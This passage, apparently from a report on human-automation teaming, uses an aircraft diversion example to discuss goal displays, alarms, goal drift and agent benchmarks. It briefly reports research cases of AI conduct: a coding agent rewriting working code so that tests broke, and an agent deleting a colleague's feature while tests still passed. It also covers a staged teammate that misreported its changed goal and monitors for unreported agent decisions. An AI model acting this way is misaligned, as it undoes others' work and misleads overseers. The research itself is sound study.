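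Checking the result isn't enough either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that agents sometimes produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so users need to review how an agent worked as well as its answer. The planning software chose the right airport for the wrong reason when the one with the least fuel use and delay happened to be next to the big hospital. A line reading "Goal: least fuel and delay" would have shown the crew that this was a coincidence while they still had time to correct the goal.

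That line is easy to trust in conventional software because the program can display the same settings it uses to rank the airports. A language model usually writes its own description of what it is doing, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that such descriptions may not match the process that produced the answer. Designers can reduce the problem by having the agent set the weights in an ordinary ranking program and showing the captain those weights. The display would still not show a choice the agent made elsewhere, such as leaving an airport off the list.

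A second program, a monitor, could look for choices of that kind. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test for such monitors. They must find important decisions that an agent didn't report to its user, including assumptions and departures from instructions, and point to the evidence. If a monitor did this well, the crew wouldn't have to read the whole trace.

### When to sound an alarm

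A display does not help a pilot who is looking at something else, so automation also needs alarms. Alarms usually sound when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, but how much time the pilot then has to respond depends on how fast the measurement is changing.

Suppose the crew needs 10 minutes to choose another airport and arrange to land there. The software sounds an alarm when the predicted fuel at landing falls to 200 kg above the required reserve. Headwinds are stronger than forecast, so this margin is shrinking.

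| Margin shrinks by | Time left when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 5 kg a minute | 40 minutes |
| 20 kg a minute | 10 minutes |
| 40 kg a minute | 5 minutes |

The alarm comes early in the first case and too late in the last. Raising the threshold to 400 kg would give 10 minutes of warning in the last case but 80 minutes in the first. The wind may well change during those 80 minutes, and the crew has other things to do.

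A better rule uses the time left. If S is the margin, r the rate at which it is shrinking, T the time people need and m some extra time for safety, the alarm should sound when

S / r ≤ T + m

With 10 minutes for the crew and 5 extra, the alarm would sound at 75 kg in the first case, 300 kg in the second and 600 kg in the third. A brief gust can make the rate jump, so the software should average it over a few minutes. The rule also needs a fixed minimum margin, because a tiny but steady margin would otherwise never set off the alarm. T is longer if the crew are already busy with the passenger.

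Sometimes the measurement doesn't change at all because the automation is compensating for the problem. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of a leaking tank that automation keeps at the right level by pumping in more water. The operators may see nothing wrong until the pump can no longer keep up, and then they have to work out quickly whether the tank or the automation has failed. An alarm on the water level would sound too late at any threshold. The useful measurement is how hard the pump is working. Similarly, diversion software that flew the aircraft faster to make up for a headwind would keep the arrival time steady while using up the spare fuel, so a display of arrival time alone would not show the problem.

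Designers can also continuously show how close the automation is to acting. Auto-GCAS, a system on some fighter aircraft, pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. McDermott and colleagues describe how two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other and touch when the pull-up begins. The pilot can see how much time is left without reading a number, and the manoeuvre doesn't come as a surprise. The National Academies report that people credit the system with saving several lives, but that it may also make pilots complacent.

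False alarms limit how early any warning can come. Suppose the choice of hospital turns out to be wrong in 20 of 1,000 diversions, and the software catches 18 of them (90 percent) but also sounds an alarm in 10 percent of the other 980. Crews would get 18 real alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one in six would be worth acting on, and pilots would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Grading messages by urgency reduces this problem. The NASA ground station used red for situations that needed immediate action, amber for those that could wait and green for advice. It also showed whether the operator or someone else had to act. An unconfirmed hospital could appear in amber and turn red if it was still unconfirmed as the aircraft neared the last point where it could change airports. However, Brandt and colleagues report that the station's spoken announcements played while the operator and the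 pilot were speaking.

### Signs that the display has failed

The clearest sign of a bad display is that people have to ask one another what the automation is doing. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role before writing the requirements. They suggest asking people to describe a time when they were confused about what the system was doing, and to explain how they would know that something was wrong with its performance, intent or assumptions. From the answers, a designer can learn what information the display is missing. For example, if dispatchers often ask why an airport is first on the list, the display needs to show the reason for the ranking.

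People may also be surprised when the automation does the right thing. Suppose the software ranks a more distant airport first because the nearer hospital has no surgeon on duty, and the captain thinks it has malfunctioned. She might override a good recommendation, and she would probably trust the next one less. Baker and colleagues note that a mismatch between what people expect and what the automation does can distort their trust even if the expectation was unfounded. Designers should therefore record these surprises as well as the software's errors, because an error log would leave out cases where the software was right.

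A lack of questions is harder to interpret, because a crew that asks nothing about the software may understand it well or may have stopped checking. In the first study of Magentic-UI, one participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

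## Keeping the goal shared when the work changes

A display can accurately show the software's goal after the crew has given that goal up. Suppose that twenty minutes into the diversion, the doctor tells the captain that the passenger's pain has gone and was probably caused by a panic attack. The screen still reads "Shortest time to a cardiac unit", and the software is still working toward that. There was no misunderstanding at the start, but the situation has changed and the software doesn't have that information.

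### Why agreement at the start doesn't last

People often work out what they want as they go. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people left out objectives they later recognised as important. People also hear things the machine doesn't. Telling the machine about each change helps, but Lou and colleagues warn that repeated updates may widen a disagreement instead of correcting it. If the captain says "no hurry now", she may mean that the flight can continue to its destination, while the software starts looking for a cheaper diversion.

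A written goal can also remain in place after the reason for it is gone. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of rule files for coding agents in which 74 percent of the directives had no stated reason. Without one, a person or an agent will have trouble telling when a directive has stopped applying.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which the context file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its code and forgets to update the file. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project twice. They followed the outdated file in 90 percent of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the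 project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as information from a tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. When Xu and Wu added one sentence giving existing code precedence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4 to 91 percent. The experiment concerned coding conventions, not purposes, but a diversion agent could fail in the same way. If the captain had typed "cardiac unit first" and the doctor's new report reached the agent as data from a cabin tablet, the agent might mention the report but still follow the instruction.

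### Build, act, drift and rebuild

In a November 2026 Microsoft Research paper, Lindley and colleagues drew on three settings to examine how teams that use AI agents lose and recover a shared basis for their work.

| Setting | Material | How the team kept in step | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small scientific team working with biological data (four participants) | March to June 2026: two group and four individual interviews, five observed working sessions, some chat transcripts | Shared files, and "question loops" in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time | Discussions that settled a question often didn't reach the files or the agent, and people who took over work got results without reasons |
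| A machine-learning research team (seven participants) | February to June 2026: a workshop, seven interviews, a follow-up survey | Quarterly objectives, two-week work cycles and regular meetings | Members thought they had the same objective but differed on priorities or on what counted as success, and often didn't notice until the next meeting |
| The researchers' own team, using a shared repository called the Assembly | March to October 2026: reflections, notes, meeting transcripts and stored files | Written goals and specifications, which agents consulted first | The written goals often stayed the same while the team's thinking moved on, and the newer reasoning lay in 186 meeting transcripts or in chats with agents that never entered the Assembly |

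Drawing on these cases and earlier research, Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which team members build enough agreement for the next step, act on it, drift apart as the work changes, and rebuild. The stages can overlap, and drift isn't always harmful, since specialists can hold different views as long as these don't lead to incompatible actions. The scientific team's question loops show how a team can build agreement. Three colleagues each gave a different answer to one question, which exposed a disagreement while they could still settle it. The machine-learning team rebuilt agreement at its meetings but hardly at all between them. Its agents made the drift worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

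A written goal therefore needs a status showing people and agents whether it is current, whether later work has replaced it, and who accepts it. This matters most at what Lindley and colleagues call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a goal of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. In the diversion, one such moment comes just before the crew asks air traffic control for a new route.

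The paper draws eight implications for design. Systems should help people and agents judge whether a record still applies, as well as retrieve it. They should show who can verify what, keep useful disagreements visible, and preserve the reasons for important decisions. They should treat clarification as part of the work and help teams maintain their conventions for recording goals. They should also show a goal's status to the people who need it, and prompt a team to rebuild agreement when the next action is serious enough to justify the effort.

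Lindley and colleagues have not tested the framework by applying it to new work and seeing whether it helps. The studies are small, one describes the researchers' own team, and the researchers used AI to help with the analysis. All three settings are knowledge work, where people can often wait until the next meeting to clear up a misunderstanding. The studies are reasonable evidence that drift occurs even in teams that work hard to prevent it, but they don't show that these remedies reduce it.

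### Negotiating a new goal

When conditions change, the team may need to notice that the old goal no longer applies and then choose a new one. In 2004 Klein and colleagues listed goal negotiation among the challenges of making automation a team player. The machine has to show its current goal and the goals it could adopt, so that the right people can choose among them. The researchers warned that a machine that can't readily represent, reason about or change its goals will interfere with coordination.

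*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) turns this idea into a design pattern. The system starts from the goal people have authorised, sets out alternatives and simulates the consequences of each. People can reject them all, and the system adopts a new goal only after someone with the authority approves it. Exploring an option must not silently change what the system does. For example, if a captain asks what it would take to reach the original destination, the system must not treat the question as an order to turn.

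After the doctor's news, the software might offer these choices (the figures are invented):

| Possible goal | Airport | Consequences | If that airport closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to a cardiac unit (present goal) | Hospital airport, in 20 minutes | Other aircraft make way | Next nearest cardiac unit |
| A medical examination today, with the least delay | Hospital airport, in 25 minutes | Normal approach | Town with the clinic |
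| Finish the flight | Original destination, in 95 minutes | Only 150 kg of fuel above the reserve, and no hospital within reach for 40 minutes | Another airport near the destination |

The first two goals lead to the same airport, so a crew that switched from one to the other might see no need to tell the software until that airport closed.

### How well present agents adapt

A language model can draw up such a table when asked, but noticing that the goal needs revisiting and then working toward the new one is harder. Researchers have begun to test parts of this. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) includes requests that turn out to be impossible, where the agent has to say so and either propose an alternative or ask for a revised goal. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) changed users' goals mid-conversation and measured how long agents took to recover. They found that high accuracy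 didn't guarantee that an agent would cope with the change.

Some changes are only implied. The doctor's news is one, because "it was a panic attack" doesn't mention airports. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. A good assistant would stop suggesting bicycle commutes, although the user never told it to. Across 400 such cases, the best model answered 55 percent of the test questions correctly. Models often found the newer fact but failed to act on it. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-5.4.

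The broadest test is *SWE-Shift*, in which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluated 17 coding agents. They saved each agent's work partway through a programming task and continued it twice, once as before and once after a relevant change. The changes included colleagues' edits, new constraints, revised goals and outdated evidence. Every agent did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in both conditions, but that rate fell from 67 to 25 percent.

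The scoring is strict, because an agent fails if it misses a single requirement, such as checking the current state before editing. Still, some of the failures would trouble any team. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a feature that a colleague had just added and still passed all 39 original tests. The results provide less evidence about revised goals in particular, which were only one of 12 kinds of change. In both cases that the researchers describe in detail, GPT-5.6 Sol failed even when the goal stayed the same.

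For five of the agents, the researchers told the agent that something had changed, showed it the current state, and removed the earlier conversation. Together these measures raised success by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11 and 18 percent. Removing the earlier conversation gave the largest gain for four of the five. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In that study, letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer barely helped it follow users who changed their minds, perhaps because training teaches models to use their context but seldom to discard any of it. People working with current agents should therefore state a change explicitly, and may do better to start a new session than to correct a long one.

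### A procedure for rebuilding the goal

The crew first needs a short list of events that trigger a check. In the diversion, these would be news from the doctor or the hospital, a change in weather or fuel, a transfer of responsibility, and any step that is hard to reverse. Software can detect some of them. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a program that runs at the start of each coding session and warns the agent if the code has changed but its written description hasn't. Diversion software could warn the crew when the reason for its goal is older than the latest message from the cabin.

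When one of these events occurs, people and automation should brief each other. The captain might say, "The pain has gone. The doctor wants her heart checked today, but it isn't urgent." The software should then apply the new goal to a situation the captain didn't mention, rather than repeat the briefing back: "Same airport, normal approach. If it closes, I would now suggest the town with the clinic." The Army officers misjudged their commander's intent in situations that the plan didn't cover, so those are the situations to ask about. The software should also list what it or the crew has already done for the old goal, such as requesting an ambulance and priority from air traffic control, because someone may have to cancel those requests.

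The next step is to record the decision and the reason for it. Molinaro and colleagues propose a lasting record of goals that separates the goals people have endorsed from those the machine has only inferred. The software can draft the entry, but the captain should confirm it. A full transcript would make the reason hard to find, so the entry should contain only what someone would need to judge the decision later.

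Someone then has to remove the old instruction, and agents rarely do so themselves. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated instructions from real software projects and gave agents 22 repair tasks with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. The agents succeeded in nearly all of the 732 runs but never repaired the instruction file. With an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more actions per run than with the correct one, an increase of a third. Deleting the command did not reduce the number of actions, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests.

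Replacing an instruction is therefore better than deleting it. If the captain only cancels "cardiac unit first", the software may return to its ordinary priorities and stop accounting for the examination. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving every standing instruction an owner, a reason, an intended effect, an event that prompts a review and a condition for deleting it. For "cardiac unit first", the owner is the captain and the reason is a suspected heart attack. Any news from the doctor prompts a review, and the instruction expires when an ambulance crew takes over or the captain ends the emergency.

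The last step is to hand the work over to another person, another agent or a new session with the same agent. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a handover note between coding agents. The note separates facts that the software recorded, such as the latest test result, from the previous agent's account of the problem, its remaining doubts and its recommended next step. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if a note leaves out rejected approaches, the new session will propose them again. It suggests testing the note by starting a session with no other information.

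An airline dispatcher coming on shift might receive this message: "The flight is continuing to the hospital airport with a normal approach. The captain decided this at 14:34. Her pain is gone, but the doctor wants her heart examined today. The original destination was rejected because there was too little spare fuel. We don't yet know whether she needs an ambulance. Reconsider the plan if the pain returns."

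### How often to check

Each check takes people away from other work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) presented a model that schedules checks on agents that make mistakes. It minimises the total time spent checking, finding an error, correcting it and redoing the work. In an experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5 percent less time with checks along the way than with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred checking along the way. These checks shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late.

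The model treats every step before a successful check as settled, but a change of goal, unlike a mistake, can make steps wrong that were right when the agent took them. An early check on the goal therefore doesn't remove the need for a later one.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that a check takes c minutes, the goal changes about once every M minutes, and the team checks every n minutes. A change then goes unnoticed for n/2 minutes on average. If all work toward an old goal is wasted, the time lost per minute of work is

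c/n + n/(2M)

This is smallest when n = √(2cM). If a check takes one minute and the goal changes about once an hour, the best interval is about 11 minutes.

| Time between checks | Minutes spent checking, per hour | Minutes wasted on an old goal, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| 11 minutes | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 30 | 31 |

Checking every two minutes wastes as much time as checking once an hour, even if people pay full attention every time. They probably won't, because most of the checks will find nothing, and a less attentive crew can notice changes later than if it checked less often. If a crew checks every n minutes and each check catches a change with probability p, the average delay before anyone notices is n(1/p − 1/2) minutes. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each check catches 90 percent of changes when the crew checks every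 11 minutes, but only 10 percent when it checks every two minutes, because people start confirming automatically. The average delay is then about 7 minutes with 11-minute checks and 19 minutes with two-minute checks.

Checks that follow a listed event avoid much of this burden, because the team does them only when there is something to discuss. But they miss any change that nobody thought to list, so the team also needs an occasional check at a fixed point. For a half-hour diversion, checks after the listed events and one before the descent would probably be enough.

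## Testing whether the goal is shared and whether that helps

A captain may brief the software, receive a sensible answer and update the record, yet still be wrong about whether the software shares her goal. Someone has to test that, preferably in a simulator before the flight. To share a goal, team members must rely on each other and correct misunderstandings, as well as have matching ideas of the goal. Researchers have mostly measured how closely those ideas match, which is the easiest part to measure, and compared that with team performance.

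### Ways to measure agreement

Most of the measures come from research on human teams and need some adapting for a machine.

| Measure | With two people | When one party is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of priorities | Each privately puts the same list in order | A researcher can read the order from ordinary software's settings. A language model can state an order, but its choices may not follow it |
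| Similarity of concept maps | Each rates how closely pairs of items are related, and the researcher correlates the ratings | Ordinary software has no ratings to give. A language model can fill in the form, with the same caution |
| Questions during a paused task | The researcher stops a simulation, hides the screens and asks about the goal and the next step | The researcher saves the software's state at the pause, or questions a copy of the agent |
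| Prediction of the other's next choice | Each writes down what the other will do before it happens | The person predicts the machine, and the machine predicts the person if it can |
| Inference from behaviour | An observer works out which goal best explains each person's actions | The observer may already know the machine's goal and need to infer only the person's |

Asking a question can change what the researcher is trying to measure. A captain who has to say why the flight is diverting may realise she hasn't heard from the doctor for a while. A question to an AI agent becomes part of the text the agent works from, and may affect what it does next. The researcher can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy. Asking several copies the same question also shows how consistent the agent's answers are.

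### A ranking example

Suppose a pilot and the planning software each rank four priorities for the diversion. (The data are invented.)

| Priority | Pilot's rank | Planner's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Arrival time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Passengers' connections | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement in one number, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With n items and differences d, it is

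ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 14) / (4 × 15) = −0.4

The pilot and the planner disagree, but a list of four items is too short to show much more than that. Nine of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so a planner that shuffled the list at random would often match the pilot just as poorly.

The correlation also treats all swaps of neighbouring items alike. A planner whose only difference from the pilot was ranking arrival time above medical care would score 0.8, and so would one whose only difference was ranking connections above fuel. The first planner could send the passenger to the town with the clinic, while the second would usually choose the same airport as the pilot. A researcher should therefore also check whether a disagreement would change a decision.

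Two parties can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose the doctor has told the cabin crew that the passenger needs no treatment, but the news hasn't reached the cockpit. An experienced captain who knew all the facts would now rank arrival time first, then connections, fuel and medical care.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pilot and planner | −0.4 |
| Pilot and a planner that copies the pilot's ranking | 1.0 |
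| Pilot and the fully informed captain | −0.4 |
| Original planner and the fully informed captain | 0.4 |

If the planner copied the pilot's ranking, the two would agree perfectly, but the planner would be worse. A test of agreement therefore also needs a test of accuracy, measured against a reference ranking from someone who has all the information.

### Why prediction needs its own test

A ranking shows each party's preferences, but not whether either party knows the other's. To test that, a researcher can describe new situations and have the pilot write down which airport the planner will choose in each.

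A pilot's score depends heavily on which situations are chosen. Suppose the planner picks the cheapest airport in each of ten situations, and in six of them that airport is also the closest to a cardiac unit. A pilot who wrongly believes that the planner puts medical care first will still predict those six correctly and score 60 percent, which looks passable. Only the other four situations, where the two goals lead to different airports, test that belief.

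A pilot who knows that the planner ranks fuel first could predict all ten of its choices, even though the pilot's ranking and the planner's correlate at −0.4. This pilot doesn't share the planner's goal but knows when to overrule it. A crew that knows its goal differs from the software's is probably safer than one whose goal matches only by luck.

Neither test covers repair. To test it, the researcher can tell one party something new, such as that the hospital has closed, and record whether the other party hears of it before the aircraft passes the turn. The researcher should test both directions, since software that reports every closure to the pilot may still fail to act on one that the pilot reports.

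### Detecting a mismatch from behaviour

A crew in a real emergency has no time for questionnaires. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to detect mismatches in team members' understanding from what they do. In one example, near the end of heart surgery, an anaesthetist gives the patient protamine to reverse heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. Protamine has to be given over 5 to 10 minutes because a fast dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee may give it all at once, as doctors do with heparin, and a sterile drape can keep the surgeon from seeing the mistake.

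The program applies Bayes' rule to each team member separately, much as the planning software could with a pilot's choice of airport. For every understanding x that the person might have, it calculates

P(x | actions) ∝ P(x) × π(a₁ | s₁, x) × π(a₂ | s₂, x) × …

Here P(x) is the starting probability of x, s is the situation at each step, a is what the person did, and π is the person's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation. The program picks the most probable x for each member and reports a mismatch if these differ.

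Seo and colleagues tested the program on 300 simulated operations. In 155 of them, the trainee had the wrong idea. When the surgeon asked for the drug, before any error, the program detected 119 of these 155 mismatches, or 77 percent. It was right in 66 percent of all operations, which implies about 65 false alarms among the 145 in which the surgeon and trainee agreed.

Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake. But about half of their simulated trainees were wrong, and real trainees are presumably wrong less often. If only one trainee in 20 were wrong and the program performed as before, about one alarm in 12 would be real, an even lower share than for the hospital alarm in the diversion.

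In a second simulation, a nurse had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel and might have misunderstood which. The program detected 76 percent of mismatches five steps after the request and 98.5 percent from the whole sequence. Waiting let the program catch more mismatches but left less time to prevent the wrong delivery.

All the team members were simulated, and the program had their exact policies. For example, the researchers had assumed that trainees who speak up more are less likely to be mistaken, and the program relied on that assumption before the dose. It may not hold for real trainees. Research on AI coaches for human teams has continued, including *Socratic* (2025).

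The method could work better when one party is an AI agent, because a researcher can run the agent through thousands of simulated diversions to estimate its policy, which would be impractical with a human pilot.

### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Researchers in Arizona ran the best-known experiments on mixed teams, using a simulated drone. A crew of three uses the drone to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies, and the photographer sets the camera and asks the pilot for a suitable height and speed. They communicate by typed chat, and each has information that the others need.

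*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared three types of pilot, with ten crews for each. The first was a "synthetic" pilot, a program built on a model of human thinking. The second was a human novice. The third was an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions.

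| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The differences between the synthetic and novice crews in team score and teamwork ratings could have been due to chance. But the synthetic crews handled the targets less efficiently, sent fewer updates and repeated their requests more often. Members of the novice and expert crews asked their crewmates fewer questions as the missions went on, which suggests that they were learning what their crewmates needed. The synthetic crews showed no such change.

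All the pilots were working toward the same goal of taking good photographs, and the researchers reported no test of whether the crews agreed about priorities, so the results concern coordination more than goals. A program with the right goal can still be a poor teammate. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) explain in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* that the synthetic pilot represented its own needs but was slow to recognise those of its teammates.

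Cooke and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from this research that a team's thinking consists of its interaction, and that measuring what each member knows misses most of it. The expert crews offer some support, since a change in one member's behaviour coincided with much better results for the whole crew. But the expert was also the best at flying, so the comparison can't separate good communication from good piloting. The theory is a useful warning against relying on questionnaires alone, but they can still help, because two crews could exchange the same number of timely messages while one pursued the wrong priority.

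In an earlier experiment in the series, all twenty crews had an ordinary participant as pilot, but the researchers told the navigator and photographer in half of the crews that the pilot was synthetic. Those crews liked the pilot more and reported less workload than the other crews. They also made more suggestions, planned less and handled targets less efficiently. Some of the gap between mixed and all-human crews may therefore come from people's expectations rather than from the machine.

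The third experiment came closest to testing goals. An experimenter posing as a synthetic pilot worked with 20 crews over ten missions and staged failures. Near the end, in a simulated cyberattack, the pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous and gave the others false information about this. The crews had become better at coping with broken displays, but they handled the attack poorly. Missing data on a screen is easy to see, but a teammate that has changed its goal and misreports it looks normal until someone checks its claims against the map.

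### When people delegate to a machine

In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Lee (2024) varied the partner's goal directly. Each of 132 participants played a doctor choosing 13 of 20 patients to treat. Every patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. Participants were to get as many points as possible while keeping the relationship total at least 10 above the profit total. For each point short of that margin, the clinic would lose 10 percent of its clients.

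After choosing, participants saw the point totals of a partner's selection but not the patients in it. They could then keep their own selection or accept the partner's. Lee told participants the partner was either a person or an automated system, but both were invented. The "aligned" partner had the best possible selection under the rules, while the "misaligned" partner had as many points overall but missed the 10-point target.

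| Result | Aligned partner (66 people) | Misaligned partner (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the best selection alone | 10 | 8 |
| Accepted the partner's selection | 39 | 0 |
| Ended with the best selection | 44 | 8 |

Nobody delegated to a misaligned partner. Of the 39 people who accepted an aligned partner's choice, 24 had a human partner and 15 had an automated one, but the difference was not statistically significant in Lee's test.

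The zero is striking, but it doesn't necessarily mean that participants considered the partner's goals. The misaligned partner's totals visibly broke a rule that carried a penalty, so participants could have rejected the offer just to avoid losing clients. A stricter test would have offered equally good selections from partners with different aims, or hidden the consequences until later. In the diversion, the crew has no score beside each airport to reveal the software's mistake.

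The two groups did about equally well alone. The aligned group then did better because its partner offered the right answer, and 34 people who hadn't found that answer accepted it. Sharing a goal helped here by making people willing to take good advice. The experiment couldn't show whether it would also help them produce a better plan together.

Lee's interviews revealed that 42 of the 132 participants followed goals of their own instead of the assigned ones, a problem that affects many experiments. Of those 42, 38 put the sickest patients first, and several said that severity should always come first in health care. For these participants, the "aligned" partner shared the experimenter's goal but not their own, which may explain some of the refusals. Researchers who assign a goal should therefore measure whether participants have adopted it.

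Some participants also said they would expect to discuss the choice with a human partner, but few thought they could do this with an automated one. People used to today's AI agents might answer differently.

### Comparisons with all-human teams

In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill summarises a review, written with colleagues, of 76 studies of people working with software agents. Teams of people and agents tended to perform worse than all-human teams. Training the whole team together consistently helped, and the quality of communication mattered more consistently than the amount. The review also found that agents needed to get better at anticipating their teammates' needs, as the drone experiments suggest.

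The review provides little evidence about sharing goals, because 70 of the studies measured performance and only six measured shared mental models. Three-quarters of the studies simulated military or emergency work, and 18 used the Arizona drone task, so weaknesses in that one experimental set-up could have affected the overall findings.

Mixed teams sometimes outperform all-human teams, as they did in *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), where all-AI teams did best. Yet people in the mixed teams rated their team's shared thinking 58 percent lower than people in all-human teams did. The most likely explanation is that the AI was better at the task, which would raise the score regardless of how well teammates understood one another. How mixed teams compare with all-human teams therefore depends heavily on the machine's skill, and machines have improved greatly since most of these studies.

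The low ratings also show that asking people whether they feel they share an understanding is a poor substitute for measuring whether they do. *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* similarly reports that believing a teammate was artificial changed how people rated the team's shared thinking, but had no significant effect on how similar their mental models were.

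### What studies of 2025 and 2026 add

Newer research has mostly improved the measures and made the old averages harder to trust. Hughes and Habli found five types of team in the papers they sorted. In one experiment, a person and an AI checked faces at the entrance to a restricted building, while in another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance drone. Both counted as human-AI teams, but a finding about one may not apply to the other. The common-ground puzzle that Poelitz and colleagues tested with GPT-4.1 is a useful advance because it measures the partners' checking as well as their success.

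In *Communication to Completion*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated software projects carried out by teams of language-model agents, with no people involved. Each agent had an alignment score between 0.01 and 1 for its understanding of a task. The score began at 0.3 and rose when the agent received useful information. Messages and meetings took simulated time, so reaching agreement did too. The table gives the results for a project in which the agents shared an estimated 40 hours of work.

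| How the agents communicated | Final alignment | Hours spent communicating | Hours to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.30 | 0 | 33.5 |
| On a fixed schedule | 0.53 | 8.1 | 36.3 |
| As much as they liked | 0.65 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| After weighing the cost | 0.55 | 7.0 | 24.8 |

The teams with the highest alignment were not the fastest. Teams that talked on a fixed schedule reached nearly the same alignment as teams that weighed whether talking was worthwhile, but finished more than 11 hours later. On these figures, a team's speed depends on when its members talk as well as how much they come to agree.

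Lu and colleagues built the assumption that alignment improves work into their simulation, so the simulation can't test it. An agent's progress was the hours it worked multiplied by its alignment score, so an agent with a score of 0.6 progressed twice as fast as one with 0.3. The results can still show that the effort of reaching agreement may outweigh its benefit, even when alignment always speeds up work.

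Robotics researchers have argued for a similar view. CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency, describes an article by Dana Kulić and colleagues that warns against assuming that more communication is better. They call for better measures of alignment and for research on when a mismatch matters and how much alignment each type of task needs. In the diversion, a crew and its software may need to agree closely on medical care and hardly at all on connections.

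### Cause or companion

A correlation between shared understanding and good results, such as the one in the meta-analysis of human teams, may mean that shared understanding improves results. But ability may account for both, as it could have with the students in the flight simulator. Success may also produce agreement, since a crew whose plan is working has little reason to argue about it.

Experiments can separate these explanations by changing only what a machine is told. Huang and colleagues did this by leaving the limits out of an agent's instructions, and their findings are good evidence that giving a machine part of the goal improves results. However, the tests concern a one-way transfer of information, not mutual reliance and repair.

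Robots allow a similar approach. Gervits and colleagues gave robots shared mental models in 2020, and *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates* examines whether robots that also act on their own initiative can help a team more than such models do. For example, a robot might remind someone of a task at the right time so that they don't have to keep track of it. Separating shared models from initiative matters because a better-informed robot may also be more active, and the activity alone could help the team.

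For the diversion, a researcher could compare two planners that are equally fast and equally clear. One has the crew's priorities, and the other has those of an ordinary day. Half of the test cases would have the big hospital beside the cheapest airport, and half would have it elsewhere. The results might look like this (again invented):

| Test cases | Right airport, planner with ordinary priorities | Right airport, planner with the crew's priorities |
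|---|---|---|
| Cheapest airport is beside the hospital | 95% | 95% |
| Cheapest airport has only a clinic nearby | 60% | 85% |

Here the crew's priorities make a difference only where the two goals lead to different airports, as we would expect if sharing those priorities caused the improvement. If the second planner also did better in the first row, it would probably have some other advantage, such as a better display. A third group of crews could use the planner with ordinary priorities but be able to see and change its ranking. If they did as well as the second group, letting people correct the goal would be about as good as giving it to the machine beforehand.

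The evidence so far makes it fairly certain that machines do better when they have the parts of the goal that affect their decisions. Teams plausibly gain further when people and machines can each tell what the other is pursuing and will point out a mismatch, but these experiments haven't isolated that gain.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants were students who had just met. O'Neill lists this as a limitation of the review, along with simulated tasks and limited consequences. Strangers have had no chance to learn each other's habits, so laboratory studies may underestimate how well an experienced crew can work with software it has used for years. The studies may also miss the complacency that years of reliable service can produce.

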